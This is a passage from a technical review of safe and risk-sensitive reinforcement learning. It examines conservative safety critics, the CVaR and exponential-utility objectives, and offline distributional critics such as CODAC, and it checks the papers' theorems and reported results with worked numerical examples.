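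If recent failures exceed χ, the threshold becomes negative. At a recent rate of 0.05 it is −0.0002, and no probability estimate can be that low. After 100 unsuccessful draws, the agent takes the least dangerous action it has sampled. This fallback is sensible, but all 100 candidates come from the same policy, so if that policy is nearly certain to drive at the stairs, they will all lead there. Some other methods hand control to a separate recovery policy, though Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two policies can conflict and leave a robot moving back and forth at the edge of the risky zone.

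The agent probably uses the fallback often, even when its failure rate is below the limit. If a policy fails in 1% of 500-step episodes, with failures spread evenly over the time steps, its discounted chance of failure at the start is about 0.002. That is ten times the threshold, so even an accurate critic would reject the average first action, and a critic that overestimates danger would reject more actions. When the agent uses the fallback, its safety depends on whether the critic ranks the sampled actions correctly, and the exact probabilities hardly matter.

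### What the theorems are worth

Theorem 1 in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' paper bounds the chance of failure after each update. With high probability,

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\le\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and this error shrinks with more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the danger advantage. The last term accounts for the change of policy, and ε_C is the new policy's largest average danger advantage, in absolute value, in any state.

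The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. If ε_C is 0.1, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx140.$$

A probability never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the overestimate cancels this term, which would take an average Δ of about 1.4. If the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, no estimated advantage exceeds 1, and the true advantage averages at least −0.1 by the definition of ε_C. The average Δ is then at most 1.1, and the bound is still about 30.

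The paper's own condition is even harder to meet. Nobody can know ε_C before the update, so the proof uses its largest possible value, 2. Δ then has to exceed 28, although the same proof limits the critic's predictions to at most 1. Tightening the policy updates doesn't solve the problem either, because the limit δ would have to be about 200 million times smaller to bring the last term down to 0.01 with ε_C = 0.1.

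The proof covers the worst effect that a small policy change could have over a long horizon, which introduces the two factors of 1/(1 − γ). Real updates may be far less harmful, but in that case the theorem does not explain why CSC is safe. The theorem also assumes that every action passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the cap of 100 draws breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

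By Theorem 2, the gap in return to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T updates, apart from a term proportional to the sum of the multipliers, divided by T. The paper treats that sum as bounded because the multiplier keeps falling. But if the multiplier falls towards a positive value, the sum grows with T and the extra term never vanishes.

According to Theorem 3, total failures grow more slowly than experience. Over T steps they are of order

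$$\sqrt{|S||A|\,T},$$

so four times as much experience brings about twice as many failures. The designer has to tighten the failure limit in proportion to 1/√t as training proceeds, and the numbers of states |S| and actions |A| must be finite. The proof also needs the overestimate to cancel the last term of Theorem 1, which the calculation above rules out at the paper's settings. The experiments had continuous states and a fixed χ, so they did not test this theorem.

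### Results in simulation

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in 2020 on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds per task and episodes of 500 steps. A point-like agent and a car each had to reach a goal without spending more than 25 steps in traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it in one task, and push a block without leaving a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand. Each catastrophic failure, such as a fall, counted as one violation. The main comparison used a χ of 0.03.

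The experiments compared CSC with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, Constrained Policy Optimization, and a safety critic that measured uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 networks. CSC reduced the failure rate by "up to 50%" relative to earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Constrained Policy Optimization and the ensemble critic eventually reached almost zero failures too, but CSC did so much earlier, which matters when each failure breaks a robot.

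Lowering the failure limit χ reduced failures but slowed learning. Even χ = 0 produced "quite a few" failures, which the paper attributes mainly to errors in the critic early in training. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting with 1,000 recorded steps labelled safe or unsafe significantly reduced failures.

These results support CSC as a whole, but they don't show how much the conservative bias contributes. Setting the weight w to 0.05, 0.5 or 5 gave almost identical performance. In the theory, w controls the overestimate, so a hundredfold change should matter. One possible explanation is that the fallback needs only a ranking of actions. The comparisons didn't include CSC with w = 0, which would have shown how much the bias contributes.

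*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) independently compared CSC's learning rule with an ordinary safety critic on two small control problems with known safe states: keeping a particle within a stretch of line, and steering a car that moves at constant speed. The critics learned from random actions, and the conservative rule was consistently worse at separating safe from unsafe states. Random data are a hard case for this rule because the policy under evaluation was the best possible safety controller, which acts very differently from a random one. The test did not include CSC's policy updates or its redrawing of actions.

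### Over-caution and weak gradients

A policy learns which actions are safer from differences in the critic's predicted probabilities of failure. If two actions have true probabilities of 2% and 30% but the critic predicts 100% for both, the policy cannot learn from the critic that the first is safer. Adding the same amount to every prediction would preserve the differences, but a bias that varies between actions distorts them, and capping predictions at 100% can erase them.

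Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, measured this effect on a simulated driving task by comparing the slopes of each critic's predicted cost with the true slopes. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. The conservative critic's predictions had the most accurate contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09, but their slopes were a poor guide for the policy to avoid the unsafe ones.

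The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) varies the strength of the bias. For each stored action, it estimates how much a small change in that example would change the critic's parameters. A large value indicates sparse data. The weight of the bias is the logarithm of one plus this value, doubled where the predicted cost is above average. After each update, a refinement step moves the predictions for the most uncertain examples towards those for nearby examples with low uncertainty.

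USC's slope error was 0.10, 83% lower than the ordinary critic's. The table gives average reward and cost per episode for six simulated tasks. The method without a critic is DDPG, a standard learning algorithm with no safety constraint.

| Task (cost limit) | No critic: reward / cost | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | CSC: reward / cost | USC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
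| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in violations of about 40%, matches the comparison with the unconstrained agent on CarButton1. USC had a lower cost than CSC on five tasks and a clearly higher reward on three. However, their costs on the four car tasks differed by at most 8%, well within the spread of the results. USC's average cost still exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks.

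CSC had a higher average reward than the ordinary critic on four tasks, by a wide margin on CarButton2. Its average was much lower only on FetchReach, where a robot arm reaches for a target, so over-caution alone does not explain the rewards.

USC's printed loss also has the same sign as the conservative Q-learning loss for rewards, so minimising it lowers the predicted cost of randomly drawn actions relative to recorded ones. A cautious cost critic would raise it. Either the printed formula has a sign error, or USC's advantage comes from something else, possibly the refinement step, since removing that step raised the cost on all six tasks.

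Over-caution can also arise without deliberate bias. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary agent trained in a grid world where stepping into water ended the episode with a penalty. After its early failures, the agent gave low values to every square and moved back and forth between two or three of them near the start. When its inputs also included the distance to the nearest water, it explored widely and learned to reach the goal.

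A robot rarely has such a distance available, so their method learns a substitute. A second network predicts how many steps remain before an unsafe state, giving a probability for each number of steps up to a fixed horizon. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input. The network trains on the agent's experience with many past policies, so its predictions depend less on the latest one. Designers can add the network to existing algorithms, including CSC. In tests on four simulated tasks with five seeds each, algorithms with the extra input learned faster and failed less during training than the same algorithms without it.

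### Other places to put the caution

Several methods from 2026 base their caution on disagreement between critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the highest prediction when the agent acts, so one critic that misses a danger can't make an action look safe on its own. All four can still miss it, and the paper calls this method a heuristic. In *BCPPO* (2026), disagreement between critics adds a penalty to the policy update, while the average predicted cost enters separately. The paper states that disagreement does not prove an action unsafe.

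*SHAPO* (2026) applies caution to the policy instead of the critic. It computes each update at slightly altered policy parameters, so that the policy does not rely on settings where a small error would do a lot of harm. In its experiments, this method improved safe exploration more when applied to the policy than to the critic. This is consistent with the weak effect of w in CSC, though SHAPO is a different algorithm.

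### Safety as a yes-or-no question

The discount factor in CSC's critic mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. With γ = 0.99, a fall that is certain to happen in 500 steps has a predicted danger of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, the same as a 0.7% chance of falling immediately.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and let the critic output only 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe:

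$$b(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\min_{a'}b(s',a').$$

The indicator i(s) is 1 if the agent has failed in state s. An action is unsafe if the agent has failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. If a robot is 40 cm from the stairs and needs 60 cm to stop, all its actions are unsafe, even though it hasn't fallen yet.

An ordinary discounted equation has exactly one solution, because each round of updates shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. Without the discount there can be many solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that all but one of them describe regions where the agent can avoid failure forever, because a state labelled safe has at least one safe action, which leads to another state labelled safe, and so on. The exception is the most over-cautious solution possible. It labels everything unsafe, which satisfies the equation because every action then leads to an unsafe state.

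To avoid it, the algorithm starts from examples that the designer knows to be safe, such as a pendulum balanced almost upright. It collects experience using only actions labelled safe, uses the equation to work out which transitions are unsafe, and retrains the network until its labels agree with the equation on all the collected data.

In a simulated pendulum task run with five seeds, falling past the horizontal counted as a failure. Training with the binary critic led to fewer failures than training with a discounted critic that received the distance to failure at every step, and the resulting policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic produced an equally safe policy only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

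The proof covers only deterministic physics and a finite set of actions, and the network satisfies the equation only on the transitions it was trained on. Randomness is the greater obstacle for a real robot, because the definition labels an action unsafe if it leaves any chance of failure. If a wheel occasionally slips on dust, nearly every route past the staircase would be labeled unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no training signal but predicts the probability of staying safe for the next H steps. An ensemble provides several such predictions, and the method leans towards the most pessimistic. A safety layer then changes the proposed action as little as possible to make it acceptable. Predicting a probability allows for a wheel that sometimes slips, but H, like a planner's horizon, has to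 be at least as long as the robot's braking time.

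## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

The critics described so far summarise future outcomes as one number, such as an expected cost or a chance of failure. A risk-sensitive agent maximises a score that gives bad outcomes extra weight, so it also needs an estimate of how widely outcomes vary. Three such scores are common, and they can rank the same two policies differently.

### CVaR, variance penalties and exponential utility

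Suppose that 90% of the delivery robot's trips have a return of 10, another 7% run late and have a return of 2, and 3% end in a fall and a return of −30. The average return is 8.24. The CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of trips. For α = 5%, that means all the falls and enough of the late trips to make up the 5%:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{0.03\times(-30)+0.02\times 2}{0.05}=-17.2.$$

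A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, which is also called the value at risk. That fails here. The 5% quantile is 2, so the shorthand includes every late trip and gives −7.6. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition that also covers such lumps of probability:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_y\Big\{y-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-X)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

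Here (y − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the return X below a target y, or zero if X is at least y. The best target is the quantile, and y = 2 gives −17.2 again.

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. Exponential utility scores a policy by

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where R is the return and a negative β makes the agent cautious. As Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, explain, this is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance when β is small. For larger values the two scores come apart. Take a second policy that is identical to the first, except that one trip in ten returns 30 instead of 10.

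| Score | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.24 | 10.24 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 3.30 | 1.00 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| CVaR at 5% | −17.2 | −17.2 |

The second policy is plainly better, but the variance penalty ranks it lower because unusually good trips also increase the variance. CVaR is the same for both policies because the improvement lies outside the tail. Exponential utility ranks the second policy higher while still weighting falls heavily. At β = −0.1, the 3% of the first policy's trips that end in a fall contribute 61% of the average inside the logarithm.

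The drawback of exponential utility is that β is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas a CVaR level is a share of trips. At β = −1, the first policy's score is −26.5, which is nearly the worst case.

### A critic for the mean and the variance

A distributional critic predicts the distribution of returns after an action, not just the average. In Worst Cases Policy Gradients, Tang and colleagues assume that this distribution is a bell curve, so their critic needs only two outputs: the mean Q(s,a) and the variance σ²(s,a). The mean follows the usual recursion, the reward plus the discounted mean at the next step. If the state and action fix the reward, the variance follows

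$$\sigma^2(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(s',a')\big]+\text{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about which state comes next. Suppose a car is about to turn left across traffic. Half the time the oncoming driver yields, and the rest of the trip has a mean return of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the driver accelerates, and the mean is 4 with a standard deviation of 3. With no reward for the turn itself and no discounting, the overall return has a mean of 7 and a variance of 5 + 9 = 14.

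For a bell curve, averaging the quantiles below α gives a closed formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=Q(s,a)-\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma(s,a).$$

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, Φ is the share of it below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The policy learns to choose actions with a high CVaR. It also takes α as an input, so one trained network can drive cautiously or boldly in the same traffic, and a user can change the setting without retraining it.

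The paper's policy-gradient theorem assumes deterministic transitions, meaning the state and action fully determine the next state. It therefore does not cover the kind of situation that motivates the method, such as the one above, where the oncoming driver may or may not yield.

Assuming that returns follow a bell curve is a bigger practical problem. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this assumption a restriction. In the delivery robot example, a critic that knew the exact mean and variance of the first policy's returns would put the 5% CVaR at −6.3, when the true value is −17.2. It would put the second policy's CVaR at −9.6 and so rank it below the first, even though the second policy is better. Gaussian CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it penalises unusually high returns as well as low ones, just as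 a variance penalty does.

### An error in the printed formula

Equation 9 of the 2019 preprint gives the coefficient of σ as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is not the standard expression. The equation uses α as a point on the horizontal axis of the bell curve, but α is a share of the area under the curve. The printed coefficient equals the standard one at a level of Φ(α), so the last column shows the fraction of outcomes it actually averages over.

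| α | Printed coefficient | Standard coefficient | Level that the printed coefficient matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.42 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 84% |

For the left turn at α = 0.1, the standard formula gives a CVaR of 0.4 and the printed one gives 4.2. An agent trained with the printed formula would never consider less than the worst half of outcomes. It would also be slightly cautious at α = 1, where it should maximise the plain average.

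This may be only a misprint, with the correct formula in the code. The driving results don't show which formula the code used, because both coefficients fall as α rises and either would make the car more careful at low α. The comparison between cautious and bold settings therefore still holds, but "α = 0.02" in the results may not mean that the policy was optimised for the worst 2% of outcomes.

### The driving tests

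In 2019, Tang and colleagues used the method to train policies for two simulated manoeuvres, an unprotected left turn and a merge, and tested them with 100 trials per setting. They also changed the simulated traffic after training to test whether the policies could handle unfamiliar conditions.

At low α, the left turns stayed free of collisions in the changed traffic. With no collisions in 100 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

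Merging went less well. In the changed task, the policy at α = 0.02 collided in 0–1% of trials but completed the merge in only 1–7%, so more than 90% of trials ended with neither a merge nor a collision. Ordinary DDPG, which maximises average return, merged in 95–99% of trials and collided in 1–5%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that their risk-averse policies generalise significantly better than those of other reinforcement-learning methods. In the merging task, that is true of collisions at most. If we take the middle of each range and count a failed merge as zero, the cautious policy is better overall only if one collision outweighs the benefit of about 37 successful merges. Most people would consider a real crash much worse than that. But a car that never merges is of little use, and one that stops at the end of a slip road is a hazard. All the evidence comes from simulation, including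 a transfer of the policies to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### Predicting quantiles, and limiting the tail

Many later distributional critics predict a set of quantiles instead of a bell curve. They learn the quantile at level α with an asymmetric loss. At α = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so it is smallest when 10% of outcomes fall below the prediction. Averaging the lowest quantiles then gives an estimate of CVaR for a distribution of any shape, including one skewed by the robot's rare falls. CODAC, the method of Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani for learning from recorded data, adds a conservative penalty to a critic of this kind.

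A distributional critic can also replace the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. The agent still maximises average return, but the limit applies to the average cost of the worst episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles, and let ε be the fraction of worst episodes. If the predicted cost meets a limit β (here a cost, not the β of exponential utility), the true average cost of those episodes is at most

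$$\beta+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\ \text{ for a limit on the tail, and }\ \frac{\beta+\delta}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for a limit on the average.}$$

With a perfect critic, a limit of 25 on the average cost allows the worst 5% of episodes to have a cost of 500 each if the others have none. A tail limit of 25 holds them to 25. If the critic's error is 5, the two bounds rise to 600 and about 47. The tail limit is much tighter, but its bound includes 4.5 times the critic's error, and that multiplier grows as the tail shrinks.

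*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with distributional safety critics and CVaR limits had fewer violations in experiments than methods that limit expected cost.

### Plans that change along the way

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its whole return can make a plan and later prefer a different one, even though it has learned nothing new about the options ahead. Suppose the delivery robot maximises CVaR at α = 20%. On half its trips, a shortcut is open and the return is 20. On the others, it comes to a junction with two routes. The fast route returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the slow route always returns 6.

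Before the robot sets out, its best plan is to take the fast route. The worst 20% of all trips are the worst 40% of those that reach the junction, and these average 7.5 on the fast route and 6 on the slow one. When the robot reaches the junction, it recalculates using the worst 20% of the outcomes still possible. These average 5 on the fast route and 6 on the slow one, so it switches to the slow route. Always switching gives a CVaR of 6 measured from the start, compared with 7.5 for staying on the fast route.

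This is called time inconsistency, and it matters for model-based agents because many of them replan at every step. It also rules out the ordinary step-by-step method of finding the best policy. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the CVaR of a whole return doesn't break down into a CVaR at each step.

One remedy is to keep the original target y and add the reward earned so far to the state. For a fixed y, the agent then minimises its expected shortfall at the end of the episode. In the example, y is 10 and the expected shortfall at the junction is 1 on the fast route and 4 on the slow one, so the robot keeps to its plan. If it had already earned 10, even a return of 0 from the fast route would leave no shortfall. The best action therefore depends on the reward already earned as well as the robot's position. *Robust Risk-Sensitive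 Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this larger state to compute an optimal policy by working backwards from the end of an episode. However, the agent receives no signal until the episode ends, which makes learning harder.

Iterated CVaR takes another way out and applies the tail average at every step:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Here h counts the steps, and V is the value of the best action in the next state. An agent with this objective never has a reason to change its plan. In the example, it chooses the slow route from the beginning.

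However, iterated CVaR is much more pessimistic than its α suggests. If a robot acts ten times a second, the probability that every step in a given second falls in the worst 10% is one in ten billion, yet iterated CVaR can base its value on such a sequence. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) prefer the CVaR of the whole return, partly because the step-by-step version is hard to interpret and can make an agent too cautious or too optimistic.

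Du and colleagues defend it for tasks in which some states are unacceptable at any moment. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any step, and whose policy must ensure that no failure leads to a crash. They argue that the CVaR of the total suits finance better, since a bad state there means a higher cost rather than fatal damage. This is a persuasive reason for choosing the objective, but α is no easier to set.

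Their learning algorithm has a bound on its regret, the total value lost by acting on imperfect policies while learning. The bound grows at least in proportion to 1/α, and for small α it also depends on how rarely the agent can reach the least accessible state. This makes sense because a cautious agent has to learn about dangers it seldom meets. To learn about them, the algorithm gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, so it may take many risks while learning, even though the policy it ends up with is cautious.

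### Learning from a few bad trips

The most common way to maximise the CVaR of a whole return comes from Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*. The agent runs N episodes, finds the α-quantile q of their returns, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

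The update makes the actions in each of the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the episode's return R_i fell below q. It ignores the other episodes, which at α = 0.05 make up 95% of the data, so the agent learns from only one episode in a batch of 20.

If the robot happens to find a good route on one trip, that trip probably falls outside the worst 5%, so the policy learns nothing from it. Researchers call this blindness to success. Early in training, the worst trips may also all have the same return, for instance because the robot never reaches its goal. Then R_i equals q in every term, and the update is zero.

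Mead and colleagues keep all the episodes but cap their returns. The agent maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is an episode's return and C is the cap, so further reward adds nothing once the running total reaches C. They prove that this gives the policy with the best CVaR if C is the α-quantile of that policy's returns. In the junction example the cap is 10, and the capped average is 9.5 with the fast route and 8 with the slow one. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm starts the cap at a minimum and moves it towards the α-quantile of the current policy's returns.

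One of their 2025 tests was a maze in which a guard stood on the short route in 20% of episodes and imposed a penalty averaging 32. Reaching the goal earned 16, and each step cost 1. With α = 0.05, all six training runs with capped returns found the longer route around the guard, while none of the six runs of the standard method reached the goal. A stronger version, built on the policy-learning algorithm PPO, found the longer route in two runs, settled on the short route in one and failed to reach the goal in three.

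The result depends on the starting cap. In both test mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value made the agent settle on the short route. A lower minimum worked better, probably because the agent at first had no reason to prefer a shorter path. In a spacecraft landing task, the method needed a good minimum from an ordinary policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

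Luo and Delage also use the discarded episodes. CVaR is the average of the return's quantiles below α, and these quantiles, unlike CVaR itself, have a step-by-step recursion. Their algorithm adds an update for a random quantile below α to the standard CVaR update, and this added update uses every episode.

They compared the new algorithm with four other CVaR methods in 2026, using ten random seeds and only 20 episodes per update. The tasks were a maze, a spacecraft landing and balancing a pole on a cart. In the maze, the new algorithm quickly settled on the safe route, while return capping didn't do so with every seed and the standard method failed. In the landing task, it was the only method that came close to always choosing the safe side, and it had the highest CVaR. In the pole-balancing task, it also kept to the quiet side and achieved a high return, whereas some competitors managed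 only one of the two. The quantile update hasn't been proven to converge from an arbitrary starting point, but designers can phase it out during training and then rely on the standard method's guarantees.

These tests are weaker evidence about accidents than they appear to be, because the danger in each is a region where the reward has random noise, usually with an average of zero, and an agent meets that noise every time it enters. A penalty on variance would discourage the same behaviour. A fall that happens on one trip in a thousand would be absent from most batches of 20 episodes, so neither the worst episode nor the lowest quantile in those batches would reflect it.

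*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of the costs that a system incurs over its long-run operation, rather than over an episode. It proves convergence to the best value for problems with finitely many states and actions.

### Exponential utility and coupled control

Exponential utility avoids the inconsistency of whole-return CVaR. Without discounting, it has an exact step-by-step recursion,

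$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Q(s',a')}\big],$$

and the reward earned so far never affects the choice of action. The difficulty is numerical. With β = −1, the robot's return of 10 becomes e^−10 and its fall becomes e^30, a ratio of more than 10^17. No neural network can learn both values accurately.

Granados and Pacheco train their critic to output the logarithm of these exponential values, then rescale and clip its updates. On a simple pole-balancing task, this worked for all four settings of β they tried, while learning the exponential directly worked for only one. They also learned the exponentials directly in a grid world with a cliff. There, β = −1 produced a path well away from the edge, but β = −10 made the values explode, so the agent never reached its goal.

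They also tested the method on three simulated walking and swimming robots with noisy regions to avoid. It kept the robots out of those regions, achieved returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods, and outperformed an earlier exponential method on every task. The designer still has to tune β for each task, and Granados and Pacheco warn that their fixes may not stabilise training in all cases.

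*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the chance of never entering a forbidden state. If d_t is the probability that step t ends in a safe state, the chance of surviving a given sequence of steps is the product of the d_t. A product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so maximising survival is an exponential-utility problem in which the reward for each step is log d_t. The objective is the long-run rate of survival. A robot with a 0.1% risk per step has a survival factor of 0.999, so at ten steps a second its chance of lasting a minute is only 55%.

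An emergency controller chooses the protective action with the highest survival rate, assuming that the regular controller takes the worst possible action. The regular controller then minimises the average cost of the task over trajectories that stay safe forever. Both learn from experience without a model, and the emergency controller learns on a faster schedule.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid and on a simplified version of the CarGoal driving task with 169 safe states. Across 100 random seeds, the trained policies had zero probability of a violation within 60 decisions. Two competing methods, which used reachability constraints with a Lagrange multiplier, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

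The zero result depends heavily on a "Shield" action, available in both tasks, that blocks dangerous moves. In the grid, it keeps the agent in place whenever a move would end in a forbidden cell. An agent that always chooses Shield is safe by construction. The competing algorithms had the same option and used it less well, so this algorithm did learn something useful, but it learned when to use a protection that the designers had already built.

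The guarantee depends on the same thing. It requires an emergency policy that is certain to keep the agent safe whatever the regular controller does. It covers only the policy that learning converges to in the limit, not the policy at any finite stopping point or the training itself, when each controller picked a random action 10% of the time. CarGoal also violates the theorem's assumption that the agent can get from any safe state to any other.

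## Cautious estimates of all outcomes from recorded data

Most of the agents described so far collect experience while they learn. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not act until training ends. This avoids accidents during training, but it also prevents the agent from correcting its mistakes through trial and error.

### Why a tail objective is not enough

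Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain only slow driving near the staircase. For slow driving, a distributional critic predicts an average return of 8 and a CVaR of 5 at the 10% level. For fast driving, its network has to extrapolate, and happens to predict an average of 12 and a CVaR of 11. An agent that maximises CVaR will therefore drive fast. The predicted spread doesn't include uncertainty due to missing data, so an untried action can look both rewarding and reliable.

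*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) tested the same kind of agent with and without fresh experience, using a quantile critic and a policy trained to maximise CVaR at 10%. In the first test, the agent collected its own data by driving a simulated car that had a 20% chance of a 25-point penalty at every step above a speed limit. It learned to stay below the limit and achieved a CVaR of 48. An agent trained with Tang and colleagues' method, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve, broke the limit on 13 steps and had a CVaR of 16, about the same as an agent that ignored risk.

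The second test used recordings of three simulated running and walking robots, with random penalties for high speed or for leaning too far. On the medium-quality recordings, the same agent's CVaR was −55, 55 and 71. ORAAC, the full method, adds a network that imitates the recorded actions. The policy makes a small correction to this network's action to improve CVaR. With this addition, the three scores rose to 214, 751 and 1,416.

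Imitation is a poor strategy if the recorded driver was reckless, and it doesn't correct the critic's errors. Ma and colleagues compared predicted with simulated returns on one walking task, using recordings of mixed quality. ORAAC's critic predicted an average return of about 770,000, while the actual average was 118.

### Lowering every quantile

CODAC, from Ma and colleagues, corrects the critic instead. Let q(τ) be the predicted return at quantile level τ, and let y(τ) be its training target, which combines the recorded reward with the critic's prediction for the next state. In a problem small enough for a table, CODAC minimises the average over all levels of

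$$w\,k(s,a)\,q(\tau)+|q(\tau)-y(\tau)|^p,\qquad k(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_D(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}.$$

The penalty weight w and the ratio k are the same as in conservative Q-learning, with π as the new policy, and p is a power above 1. For p = 2, the minimum is at

$$q(\tau)=y(\tau)-\frac{w\,k(s,a)}{2}.$$

An action with probability 0.5 under the new policy but 0.1 in the data has k = 4. With w = 1, one update lowers all its quantiles by 2. If there is only one other action, it has probability 0.5 under the new policy and 0.9 in the data, so its k is −0.44 and its quantiles rise by 0.22.

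Every quantile moves by the same amount, so the average and the CVaR do too. The penalty makes unfamiliar actions less attractive without changing the predicted spread, and the CVaR objective then uses that spread to discourage risky actions. The shifts also accumulate over time, so a shift of 2 per step would total 200 at γ = 0.99 if every later action were equally unfamiliar.

### The lower bound and its assumptions

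Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no predicted quantile is above the true one, as long as the shift for every state and action is at least

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{5|S|}{n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

Here n(s,a) is the number of times the data contains action a in state s, and ζ is the lowest density of the return distribution between the worst and best possible returns. A lower bound on every quantile also gives a lower bound on the average and on CVaR at any level.

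The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a critic that can represent any smooth distribution, and recordings of every action in each state that the data cover. It also assumes that returns are spread over the whole range without gaps. The delivery robot violates this last condition because its trips return only 10, 2 or −30. Many safety problems will violate it too, since a rare accident is usually far worse than any ordinary outcome.

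Another condition is that k must be positive for every action, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If the new policy gives one action a higher probability than the data does, it must give another a lower one. A footnote fixes this by adding a constant to k. In the example above, the constant is 1.44, the two reductions become 2.72 and 0.5, and the difference between the actions stays the same. But the theorem does not cover the working algorithm, because it leaves the constant out.

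The required shift is also very large. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 recordings of each pair and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 2.3. The factor 1/ζ is at least as large as the range of possible returns, because a density cannot add up to more than 1. The shift is therefore at least 2.3 times that range, which pushes the predictions below the worst possible return. CAP's theoretical penalty was unusable for a similar reason.

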